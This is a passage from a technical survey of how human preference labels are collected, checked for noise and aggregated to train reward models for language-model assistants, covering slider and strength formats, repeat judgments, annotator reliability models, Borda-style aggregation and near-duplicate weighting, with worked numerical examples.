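Suppose annotator P-0412 again compares the two letters to the landlord. The record depends on what the interface asks for:

| Format | Invented record |
|---|---|
| Pick one | Formal letter chosen |
| Slider | Formal letter 82, casual letter 35 |
| Strength scale | Formal letter "much better" |
| Explanation | "I've never met him, so the joke feels wrong." |
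| Response time | Formal letter chosen after 4 seconds |

Picking one response is quick and produces the kind of label the Bradley-Terry loss uses. But a near tie and an overwhelming preference produce the same label. *MixDPO* (2026) points out that people hold some preferences more strongly than others, while most training methods treat them all as equally strong.

PRISM used a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored its position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that participants would not fix on one and reuse it in later conversations. Kirk and colleagues wanted a format that encouraged personal judgment and recorded how strongly people felt. They also reasoned that researchers can turn scores into a ranking but can't recover scores from a ranking. For example, two letters scored 82 and 35 would be ranked the same way as two scored 22 and 15, even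 though the first pair includes a good letter and both letters in the second are poor.

In the same paper, Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that placing a slider takes more thought than picking a winner, which makes each person's scores noisier, and that scores are harder to compare between people. If P-0412 gives nearly everything between 70 and 95, a gap of 10 points may mean as much as a gap of 30 from someone who uses the whole scale. A team can rescale each person's scores to the same spread, but this makes someone whose preferences really are mild look as opinionated as everyone else. Small gaps may mean nothing, and Kirk and colleagues used a tie threshold of five points when they ranked the models. Exact ties are also fairly common. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), which reanalyses the PRISM scores, counted 482 opening sets with a tie for first place, or about 6% of all conversations.

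Comparisons may be more reliable than scores. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) cites a 2017 study by Carlson and Montgomery in which annotators' comparisons measured features of texts more reliably than experts' direct ratings. But those annotators judged properties such as how negative an advertisement was, not which text they preferred. A team can also use both. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised models, participants ranked four models and then rated them on sliders.

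A strength scale is a compromise between a simple choice and a slider. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) describe an Nvidia dataset for which annotators said whether one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other. Annotators could reject both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look harder for small differences. They had also rated each response separately on a five-point scale. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one response, so the comparison picked up differences that the ratings missed.

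The strength labels also improved the reward model. Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss for each comparison by its strength, from 1 to 3, so a "much better" label had three times the influence of a "slightly better" one. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 91.5% to 92.7%. Using the strength as a minimum gap between the two scores did not help.

An explanation can show which difference between the responses mattered to the annotator. Without one, a choice of the formal letter might reflect its tone, its length or its mention of a repair deadline. Annotators explained 44% of their choices in Community Alignment, while PRISM participants commented once at the end of each conversation, in 29 words on average. Explanations are harder to train on than to collect. Wang and colleagues trained a model to write out the annotators' reasons before naming the better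 response, and it scored 88.1%, compared with 90.0% for the same kind of model when it only had to name the better response. They had fewer than 7,000 training examples, so a larger or more structured set of explanations might do better.

### Learning how strong a preference is

Response time takes no extra effort to collect, and psychologists have found that people tend to decide faster when they have a stronger preference. But some people read faster than others, and long responses take longer to read. *ResponseRank*, published in December 2025, deals with this by comparing times only within a group of similar comparisons, such as those from one annotator. It uses only the order of the times, so it doesn't need a set number of seconds that indicates a strong preference.

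Suppose one annotator makes three choices, in 3, 6 and 12 seconds. Let *s₁*, *s₂* and *s₃* be the reward model's predicted gaps between the chosen and rejected response in each. The method treats the three comparisons as a ranking from strongest to weakest, and adds an imaginary fourth entry at the bottom with a gap of zero. The probability of the whole ranking is

$$P = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{s_3}}{e^{s_3}+1}$$

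Each fraction is the chance that the next comparison in the ranking comes ahead of everything below it. The 1 in each denominator stands for the imaginary entry, which pushes the model to predict a positive gap for every chosen response. If the predicted gaps are 2, 1 and 0.5, the ranking has a probability of about 18%. If they are 0.5, 1 and 2, so that the slowest choice has the largest gap, the probability is about 3%. The Bradley-Terry model would score both sets of gaps equally, because all three predicted winners are correct either way. With a single comparison in the group, only the last fraction remains, which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

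With simulated response times, the method matched the Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% as much data. It was less successful with real ones. On MultiPref, whose annotators also filled in several other fields, response time was a poor guide to strength of preference. Using the annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference raised the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues found a larger gain from stated strength, perhaps because they combined labels from several people and discarded cases of wide disagreement.

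The best signal on MultiPref was how many of the four annotators agreed, which raised the score by 3.0 points. Agreement is useful for a shared assistant but can be misleading for a personalised one, because it doesn't measure how strongly each person holds a preference. In the population where 70% prefer formal answers and 30% prefer casual ones, annotators will often split over a pair of letters even though nearly all of them feel strongly. A method that relies on agreement would treat these preferences as weak, but a user-specific reward model needs to learn them. A strength label or slider score from each person is therefore a better choice for personalisation, even though it is noisy.

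### Asking for an opinion or imposing a rubric

Annotators also need to know whose standard to apply. Community Alignment's instructions are headed "Personal Opinion Only" and tell people to ignore what the company or anyone else might value. PRISM likewise gave no guidelines on what makes a good response.

Wang and colleagues instead gave their annotators a rubric, a fixed set of criteria that they had to consider in order: whether a response followed the instructions, whether it was correct, its formatting, and its clarity. Annotators were expected to search the internet when unsure of a fact, and to prefer the shorter response if everything else was equal. Personal preference could make one response only "slightly better" than the other. Under these rules, P-0412 and P-0977 might well choose the same letter to the landlord, despite their opposite tastes.

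The researchers then removed much of the remaining disagreement. For each task, they kept the three most similar labels and dropped the 10% of tasks where even those were far apart. They also dropped the 22% of samples where the average rounded to no preference. Agreement, measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. This filtering makes sense if each task has a right answer and a large spread means someone made a mistake. In a user-specific dataset, it would delete many of the comparisons that distinguish one person from another.

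Many prompts call for both a shared standard and a personal one. A letter that misstates a landlord's legal duties is worse for everyone, but its tone is up to the sender. MultiPref's annotators judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately and also gave an overall preference, so a developer could hold all responses to one standard of truth and still learn each person's taste.

Question order may matter, because someone who has just ticked several boxes for one response may feel obliged to prefer it overall. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, asked for the overall choice first and locked it before showing the detailed questions. This was meant to record people's immediate judgment and stop them from changing it to fit their later reasons.

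## Telling real disagreement from error

Suppose one annotator prefers a formal letter to a landlord and another prefers a casual one. They may have different tastes, or one of them may have misread a draft, clicked the wrong button or not cared much about the choice. The labels would be the same in every case, so the simplest way to learn more is to ask both annotators to choose again.

### Asking the same person twice

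In a small test reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 (68.0%). They repeated their choice in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when they had first called the response "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better".

A simple model turns these rates into an error rate. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person has a fixed preference in every comparison, and that each label matches it with probability *p*. Two labels agree if both match the preference or both miss it, so the rate of repeat agreement is

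$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Setting *a* to 0.68 gives *p* = 0.8, so one label in five goes against the person's own preference. A reward model that represented everyone's preferences perfectly would still predict only 80% of the labels. Two people with the same taste would agree 68% of the time, and two people with opposite tastes 32% of the time.

The 80% limit is a best case that assumes every comparison is equally hard. If people instead had a firm view on 36% of comparisons and chose at random on the rest, they would also repeat themselves 68% of the time, but nobody could predict more than 68% of their labels. Other mixtures of easy and hard comparisons give limits between 68% and 80%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* notes that its reward model's accuracy on strong preferences, 72.8%, approaches the 73.9% repeat rate. If those comparisons are equally hard, the real limit could be as high as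 85%, so the reward model may have more room to improve than the repeat rate suggests.

The model also assumes that people didn't remember their first answers and that their tastes didn't change in three days. If they did remember, they would look more consistent than they are. The model doesn't allow for ties either, but participants could answer "about the same", so someone who moved from a slight preference to a tie counted as disagreeing with themselves. With only 75 comparisons, the true repeat rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%, which puts *p* between 0.69 and 0.88. The uncertainty is wider still because only ten people took part, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be chance.

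### Comparing people with themselves and with each other

Repeat agreement is much more useful when compared with agreement between people, as the earlier 70/30 example showed. If *p* is 0.8 instead of 0.9, one person asked twice gives the same answer 68% of the time, but two strangers agree only 53% of the time. This comparison was not possible in the memory study because its participants all judged answers to their own prompts.

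One conflict is only weak evidence that two annotators really disagree. Under the same numbers, when P-0412 picks the formal letter and P-0977 picks the casual one, the probability that their tastes really differ is 61%. If both repeat the comparison and stick to their choices, it rises to 85%.

*Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) measured how consistently people rated ambiguous pictures. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with their own ratings from five months earlier and at about 0.67 with other people's. Much of the disagreement between people was therefore noise that would remain even if everyone saw the pictures the same way.

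In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, every rating was within one point of the original. Different annotators' ratings of overall similarity correlated at only 0.47. Agreement within one point is a lenient standard on a five-point scale, but the pattern suggests that the annotators applied different standards, each fairly consistently.

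Without exact repeats, a team can look for habits that each annotator shows across many items. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four annotators who judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained their answers. Given a single label and explanation, a classifier identified the annotator 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Given the average of fifty, it was right 96% of the time. Explanations reflect writing habits as well as opinions, so a classifier given only the choices would probably need more than fifty to do as well.

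### Labels with no preference behind them

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators do the same. Some labels therefore reflect neither a preference nor a mistake. A few PRISM participants happened to score the same response to the same prompt more than once. One of them typed "Hello", got a standard greeting, and scored it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

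Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points, and sorted them by likely cause. They judged that in 25 cases the content gave no basis for a preference, as with the greeting. In 14, people seemed to form a view on the spot and could reasonably form a different one next time. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive afterwards. Four cases looked like confusion or careless reading, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

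The researchers picked these cases for their large gaps, so the counts don't show how common such inconsistency is. Across all 683 pairs of identical or nearly identical items that the same person had scored, 20% had scores that differed by 15 points or more. Some of these differences may come from the design of PRISM, where people often scored a response next to several others, and a plain greeting can look worse beside a livelier one.

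Repeats also don't reveal when annotators interpret the question differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may answer consistently and still disagree with the other. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that this calls for a clearer question, whereas a real difference in values may call for personalisation.

### Why annotators disagree

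For *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, to find out why annotators disagree. The datasets' developers had published only merged labels. MultiPref used 189 people recruited through Prolific, and four of them labeled each pair of responses. For Nvidia's HelpSteer2, about 1,000 US crowdworkers rated the responses in 12,000 pairs, with three to five people rating each pair.

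One study counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a strong preference. By this standard, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. In 11% and 15% respectively, each response had an annotator who strongly preferred it.

They then read 100 pairs that divided annotators from each dataset and identified ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

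| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
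| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken content | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One MultiPref prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators compared answers of 356 and 53 words. Refusals caused a much larger share of the disagreement in MultiPref, where some prompts came from a collection designed to provoke harmful answers.

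Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' errors. The table makes this plausible but doesn't establish it. The "errors" in the last row are mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts, which some annotators missed or minded less than others. No row covers annotators who weren't paying attention. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, so a researcher who looks for a sensible reason for a disagreement will usually find one, even if an annotator simply clicked carelessly.

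The amount of disagreement also isn't enough to tell real disagreement from error. If four people with identical tastes each gave the right label 88% of the time, they would disagree on about 39% of pairs by chance alone. This calculation ignores ties and strength of preference, but it shows why a team needs repeated judgments. Neither dataset's published description reports any.

Whatever its source, standard reward models don't detect this disagreement. The researchers tested whether a model gives divided pairs a smaller score gap than pairs people agree on. Standard models did so in only 40% to 49% of comparisons, below the 50% expected by chance. Training on every individual label instead of the majority vote made almost no difference. Models that predict a range of scores for each response reached up to 65%.

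### What agreement filters remove

Nvidia's own team, Wang and colleagues, took the opposite approach and removed most of the disagreement before training. The labels run from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Their filter drops a pair if its three most similar labels are more than two points apart or if the average of those three rounds to zero. The first two rows below are examples from the paper, and the third is invented.

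| Labels | Three most similar | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | Dropped, because they are 4 points apart |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | Dropped, because the average rounds to 0 |
| −3, −3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | Kept as "much better" |

In the third row, two of five people strongly prefer the first response, but the filter discards both labels and records the strongest possible preference for the second. With one fewer vote for the second response, it would have dropped the pair. The filter therefore drops evenly split pairs and discards the minority's labels in lopsided ones.

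The filter left 7,118 pairs. Part of the resulting rise in agreement is automatic, since discarding the labels furthest from the rest would raise agreement even among people who clicked at random. However, a reward model trained on the filtered data was very accurate on a shared benchmark. For a user-specific dataset, it would be safer to keep every label, mark the suspicious ones and decide later whether to exclude them.

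Filtering out inconsistent annotators introduces its own bias. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One person gave a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems a score of 100 and another such request, worded differently, a 0. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, because consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average.

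Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency skews the data towards leniency. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select for strict raters. The researchers also say that nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces better reward models.

### Checking whether people are paying attention

Questions with a known answer are the safest way to catch carelessness, because the answer doesn't depend on taste. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of how people feel about advertisements in AI responses, included an attention check with a verifiable answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* included pairs of identical responses to see whether annotators noticed. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of its 972 original judgments (16%) for failed attention checks, incomplete pairs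 or other abnormal behaviour.

Reversing the order of a repeated pair also helps, because someone who always clicks the response on the left looks perfectly consistent if the order stays the same and perfectly inconsistent if it changes. Wang and colleagues found that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Annotators may tend to favour whatever they read last, or the second response may more often have come from a better model.

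You can learn little about individual annotators from a high reliability score for a whole dataset. When *LLMAdBench* split its labels into random halves, the average preferences in the two halves had a reliability of about 0.97. Such averages can be very stable even when individual labels are noisy, because the errors cancel out. The paper warns that the figure is not an upper limit on how well a person could do.

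Many companies have an expert check a sample of each annotator's work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, explain why this works badly for preferences. In their model, an annotator judges a share *η* of the items carefully and guesses on the rest. The chance that the annotator agrees with the expert is

$$\frac{1 + \bar{c}\,\eta}{2}$$

where *c̄* measures how far the two share clear preferences. If *c̄* is 0.2, a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 60% of the time, while one who guesses on a fifth of the items agrees 58% of the time. An expert would have to check a great many labels to see that difference. On three of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal test needed about 100 to 500 labels per annotator.

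They recommend giving annotators some items twice instead. The chance of agreeing with oneself is

$$\frac{1 + \eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

where *δ* allows for careful people who waver. With *δ* at 0.2, the same two annotators repeat themselves 90% and 82% of the time, which is a much easier difference to spot.

This advantage depends on *δ* being small. If all ten participants in the memory study were fully careful, their 68% repeat rate implies a *δ* of 0.64. The two annotators would then score 68% and 64%, so repeats would separate them only slightly better than the expert check does. The repeat rate alone also can't distinguish a careful person facing close comparisons from a careless person facing easy ones. Repeats chosen to test attention should therefore have an obvious difference between the responses. Even then, someone who always picks the longer response without reading it will pass.

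Explanations can help with the remaining cases. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 items, wrote 1,933 explanations of their labels, and then reviewed their own explanations and each other's. The study found that errors were often hidden among legitimate differences of interpretation. A similar review of preference labels could catch an annotator who misread a draft. But other annotators can't overrule P-0412's feeling that a joke is wrong for a landlord they have never met.

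### When a preference changes

A person who reverses an earlier choice may have changed their mind. The timing of repeats can help separate this from noise. Suppose again that *p* is 0.8, and that one person in five switches between preferring formal and casual letters within three months. Repeats would agree 68% of the time on the same day and 61% of the time three months apart. In practice, people remember their earlier choices better on the same day than three months later, so some of the drop would come from forgetting.

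Real changes in preference also tend to follow a pattern. Someone who comes to want longer answers will reverse earlier choices mainly when the responses differ in length, and will keep doing so, whereas noise scatters reversals across all kinds of comparisons. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy built PEARL, their method for choosing responses, around this idea. PEARL keeps a running average of its prediction errors for each user. When an error is larger than usual, it increases its uncertainty estimate for the features involved in that choice and leaves the other features' estimates unchanged.

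The researchers tested PEARL by changing the preferences of some PRISM users partway through a simulation. PEARL did 4 percentage points better than a method that always picked the response it currently predicted to be best, and the two did about equally well when preferences stayed the same. Models that stopped learning did worse than random choice. Because the researchers imposed the changes, the experiment shows how to follow a shift in taste but not how often real people's tastes shift. Recording the date of each label takes little effort and lets a team check for such shifts in its own data.

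### Estimating error and taste together

Several recent methods estimate the reliability of each annotator from the labels themselves, with no expert or known answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes one common approach, which adds a reliability number for each person to the Bradley-Terry model. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use this form:

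$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid u) = \sigma\big(\beta_u\,(r(y_1) - r(y_2))\big)$$

An annotator's reliability, *β_u*, is 1 for an ideal annotator, 0 for someone who clicks at random, and −1 for an "adversarial" worker who tends to pick the worse response. The algorithm alternates between estimating the scores and the reliabilities, and it performs well in tests with many random clickers.

The model is weak for personalisation because it uses the same scores for everyone. If the formal letter scores 2.2 more than the casual one, an annotator with a reliability *β_u* of −1 picks the casual letter nine times in ten. Someone who sincerely prefers casual letters makes the same choices, so the model would class them as adversarial. If formality decides only one comparison in ten, their reliability falls slightly, but the model still treats each of those choices as an error.

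*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar assumption. Its method infers a hidden "true preference" for each comparison, rates annotators by how often they match it, and gives less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagree. On a consistency scale from 0 to 1, a unanimous pair scores 1 and a three-to-two vote among equally reliable people scores just 0.03, though the divided pair keeps at least half the unanimous pair's weight in training. Huang and colleagues say they don't mean to force a single correct answer on people, but annotators who consistently hold a minority preference would still get a low reliability rating.

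*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) separates real disagreement from error by allowing a different true label for each group of annotators. The paper simulates 150 annotators, 80% from one group and 20% from another, who sometimes answer at random. NUTMEG's estimates of each annotator's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older method that assumes one true label per item. Ivey and colleagues warn that a team using MACE could conclude that its annotators are poor when they are good but disagree.

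But NUTMEG requires each person's group as an input, and it assumes that everyone in a group shares the same view. That suits a dataset in which opinions vary with age or religion. A preference for casual letters may not be linked to any trait a survey would cover, in which case the team would have to group people by their past choices.

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) attribute variation in labels to item difficulty, annotators' lasting habits and momentary noise. They fit one version of their model in which each item has a single true label and another in which the true label can differ from person to person, then compare the two to judge whether a team should merge labels or personalise. A developer could use this comparison to find, for instance, that factual questions have a shared answer and questions of tone do not.

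No statistical method can fully make up for a lack of repeated judgments. If each person judges an item only once, an unusual opinion about that item looks the same in the data as a mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues note that annotators in the most widely used preference datasets rarely judge the same response twice. Adding repeats is fairly cheap. If 2,000 people give 50 comparisons each and five of those are repeats, the team spends 10% of its budget and gets 10,000 repeated judgments, enough to measure how often people make the same choice again to within about one percentage point.

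Five repeats are far too few to judge one person, though. If a team dismissed everyone who matched their earlier choice in two or fewer of the five, it would lose about 19% of honest annotators with a 68% repeat rate. Someone clicking at random would match in four or more about 19% of the time.

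## Training one reward model on labels that conflict

Even after a team deals with careless annotators and unclear questions, many labels still conflict because people want different things. A developer that gives everyone the same assistant has to combine those labels into one set of scores. It can do this in several ways, which can rank different responses first even when the labels are the same.

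### Majority votes, individual votes and soft labels

The simplest method is to record the response that most annotators preferred and discard the other votes. If three of four annotators choose the formal letter to the landlord, the reward model learns from the same label as if all four had chosen it.

The developer can instead train on all four votes, or on a soft label, which here is 0.75. If *p* is the share of annotators who preferred the first response, and *d* is the gap between its score and the other response's, the soft-label loss is

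$$L = -\,p\,\log\sigma(d) \;-\; (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-d)$$

This is the average of the ordinary Bradley-Terry losses for the four votes. Its slope is σ(*d*) − *p*, so the loss is lowest when the predicted share equals the observed one, here at a gap of about 1.1. With a majority label, *p* is 1 and the slope never reaches zero, so every training step on that pair widens the gap. Only other comparisons or the end of training limit it.

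*Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) explains that training on one randomly drawn vote at a time has, on average, the same objective as training on the soft label. The main practical difference is that training on every vote gives a pair with five annotators more influence than a pair with three, while soft labels count both equally. Soft labels are imprecise when there are few votes. If 66% of people prefer a response, the share among four annotators will typically be off by about 24 percentage points.

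Outside preference data, there are benefits to training on soft labels, which record how annotators' votes split, instead of majority labels. In three image and text classification datasets, *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) found that soft labels matched or improved accuracy and brought predictions 32% closer to the annotators' split, on average. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) links majority labels to overconfident classifiers when annotators disagree about whether a post is hateful or merely offensive. It only hypothesises that the same happens in reward models.

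The evidence from reward models is weaker. Zhang and colleagues studied the divided pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Their Bradley-Terry model predicted MultiPref annotators' choices with 66.3% accuracy after training on majority votes and 64.8% after training on every vote. Training on every vote made the model less confident about divided pairs, but also about pairs where annotators agreed, for which its average confidence in the response it favored fell from 79% to 67%.

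Many datasets have only one vote per pair. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, filled the gap by asking a Llama model for ten judgments of each pair. They used the level of agreement to set a margin *m*, which is 1 if all ten judgments agree, 0.6 if eight do and 0 for an even split. The loss becomes

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) - m\big)$$

so the reward model has to separate the scores further when the ten judgments agree. To test this, three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. On 106 prompts with several acceptable answers, the correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On 44 prompts with one correct answer it stayed at 0.80.

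This is a modest gain on a small test, and the target was annotators' guesses about other people, not a count of real preferences. Ten samples from one language model may also differ less than ten people would, or differ in other ways. An evenly split pair still gets the ordinary loss, which favors whichever response the one human annotator happened to choose. Nvidia's researchers tried a similar margin based on how strongly annotators preferred a response, without success.

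### Why ordinary training behaves like a Borda count

Soft labels preserve the split on each pair, but the reward model still has to fit all the pairs with one score per response. Suppose 55% of people rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Everyone always picks the response they rank higher, and the team collects equal numbers of votes on each pair. Adding up the share of people who prefer each response to each of its rivals gives

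- A: 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10
- B: 0.45 + 1.00 = 1.45
- C: 0.45 + 0.00 = 0.45

These totals are Borda scores. B has the highest score, although a majority prefers A to B and to C.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses in the same order when the data leave out something that affects people's choices, such as who they are. In this example, the best-fitting scores are 0 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C:

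| Pair | Share who prefer the first response | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 55% | 37% |
| A and C | 55% | 73% |
| B and C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, but the totals are right. A's predicted shares are 0.37 and 0.73, which add up to the 1.10 in the data. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that this always happens. At the lowest loss, changing the score of any response *y* slightly makes no difference, so

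$$\sum_{z \neq y}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) \;=\; \sum_{z \neq y}P(y \succ z)$$

where *z* runs over the other responses and *P* is the observed share of votes. The left side is the response's predicted total and the right side is its Borda score. Raising a response's score raises its predicted share against every rival, so the response with the highest Borda score must also have the highest reward.

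If the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before training, A wins instead, because it wins two pairwise votes while B wins one and C wins none. Ranking responses by the number of pairwise votes they win is called the Copeland rule. Taking a majority vote looks like routine data cleaning, but it can change which response the assistant learns to give.

The Borda result assumes unlimited data and a separate score for every response. Real reward models calculate scores from features that many responses share, which can cause a worse failure. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes a proof that a linear reward model can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the other.

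### When B is a good compromise

Whether B should win depends on how strongly people feel, which their choices don't show. Suppose people could rate each response from 0 to 1. These two sets of ratings produce exactly the same votes:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mild majority** | | | |
| Ratings from the 55% | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Ratings from the 45% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
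| **Strong majority** | | | |
| Ratings from the 55% | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Ratings from the 45% | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |

With the mild majority, B is a reasonable compromise because A's supporters like B nearly as much and everyone else dislikes A. With the strong majority, choosing B is a mistake because it badly disappoints 55% of people and improves the result only slightly for the rest. Critics of Borda also object that it favors bland responses that few people mind over distinctive ones that some people love.

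Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students in the United States. Training on their choices makes the assistant mention the grants less, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts the students who need the money. A majority vote would have the same effect because it also lacks information about how strong each preference is, so the problem is not specific to Borda. They also prove that ordinary training ranks responses by average benefit if individual differences act like random noise with the same spread around every response. This assumption is more plausible for minor differences in wording than for financial aid.

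Borda also rewards tactical voting. If supporters of A making up 40% of all annotators falsely ranked B last, B's total would fall to 1.05 and A would win. Paid workers have little reason to do this, but an organised group of product users might.

Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't score responses. It looks for an assistant whose answers would get at least half the votes, on average, against any other assistant's. In this example it always gives A, because A wins both of its contests. If majorities preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, it would give a mixture of the three. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the methods by their worst case, measured as the best achievable average benefit divided by the benefit the assistant delivers. When people choose very consistently, the worst case for ordinary training is at least about twice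 as bad as for Nash learning. But a better worst case doesn't guarantee a better result every time. With the mild majority, Nash learning would choose A, with an average rating of 0.55, over B, with 0.89.

### How near-duplicate responses change the result

B wins in this example only because C is among the candidates. Without C, A would win by 55% to 45%. A response's score therefore depends on which other responses the team happened to generate. Language models often generate the same answer many times in slightly different words.

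Suppose the candidates include nine versions of A that people can't tell apart, along with B and C. Each version of A gets half the votes against each of the other eight and 55% against each of B and C, so its vote shares add up to 5.10. B gets 45% against each version of A and all the votes against C, which adds up to 5.05. A now wins, although nobody's preferences have changed.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, correct for this by giving less weight to responses that resemble others. They represent each response as a point in space, with similar responses close together. A response's weight *w* is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. The loss then multiplies each pair by both weights:

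$$L_w = -\sum_{y \neq z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

plus a small penalty on large scores. In one of their examples, three responses sit at corners of a square, and the one in the top right corner has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate beside it leaves the original with 0.025 and gives the newcomer 0.395, so the two together have about as much weight as the original had alone. In the example with nine versions of A, if the versions share one third of the total weight and B and C have a third each, B wins again.

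Procaccia and colleagues tested the correction on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. After the researchers added near-duplicates, the topic that the standard reward model scored highest changed from romance to art, while the weighted model's scores hardly changed.

The experiment shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it does in real datasets. The correction depends on how the developer measures similarity, and it assumes that people are nearly indifferent between near-duplicates. If C were a slightly clumsier version of B and everyone noticed, B would still win even if B and C shared half the total weight. It may be simpler to change what annotators see. For example, having the model write its candidates together, as in Community Alignment, should produce fewer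 duplicates.

### Predicting a range of rewards

A reward model can also estimate how much people differ about a response. Siththaranjan and colleagues train one version to predict an average reward *μ* and a spread *s* for each response. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the loss for a comparison is

$$L = -\log\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(y^+)-\mu(y^-)}{\sqrt{s(y^+)^2+s(y^-)^2}}\right)$$

Suppose a formal letter is worth 1.1 to the 70% of people who prefer formal answers and −1.1 to the other 30%. Its average value is 0.44 and its spread is about 1. A neutral letter is worth 0 to everyone, so it has no spread. An assistant that maximises the average writes the formal letter, but if the developer subtracts half the spread from each average, the neutral letter scores slightly higher. The method shows the disagreement, but the developer still has to decide how much weight to give it.

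The researchers tested this on Anthropic's data, which combine labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. They measured how often a reward model scored a harmful response to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training, above a safe one. A standard model did so 25.1% of the time. Another version of their method predicts a probability for each of several possible reward values. Its rate was 32.1% when they scored responses by the average prediction, but 13.4% when they used an estimate from the low end of the range. With the low estimate, accuracy on helpfulness was two percentage points below the standard model's.

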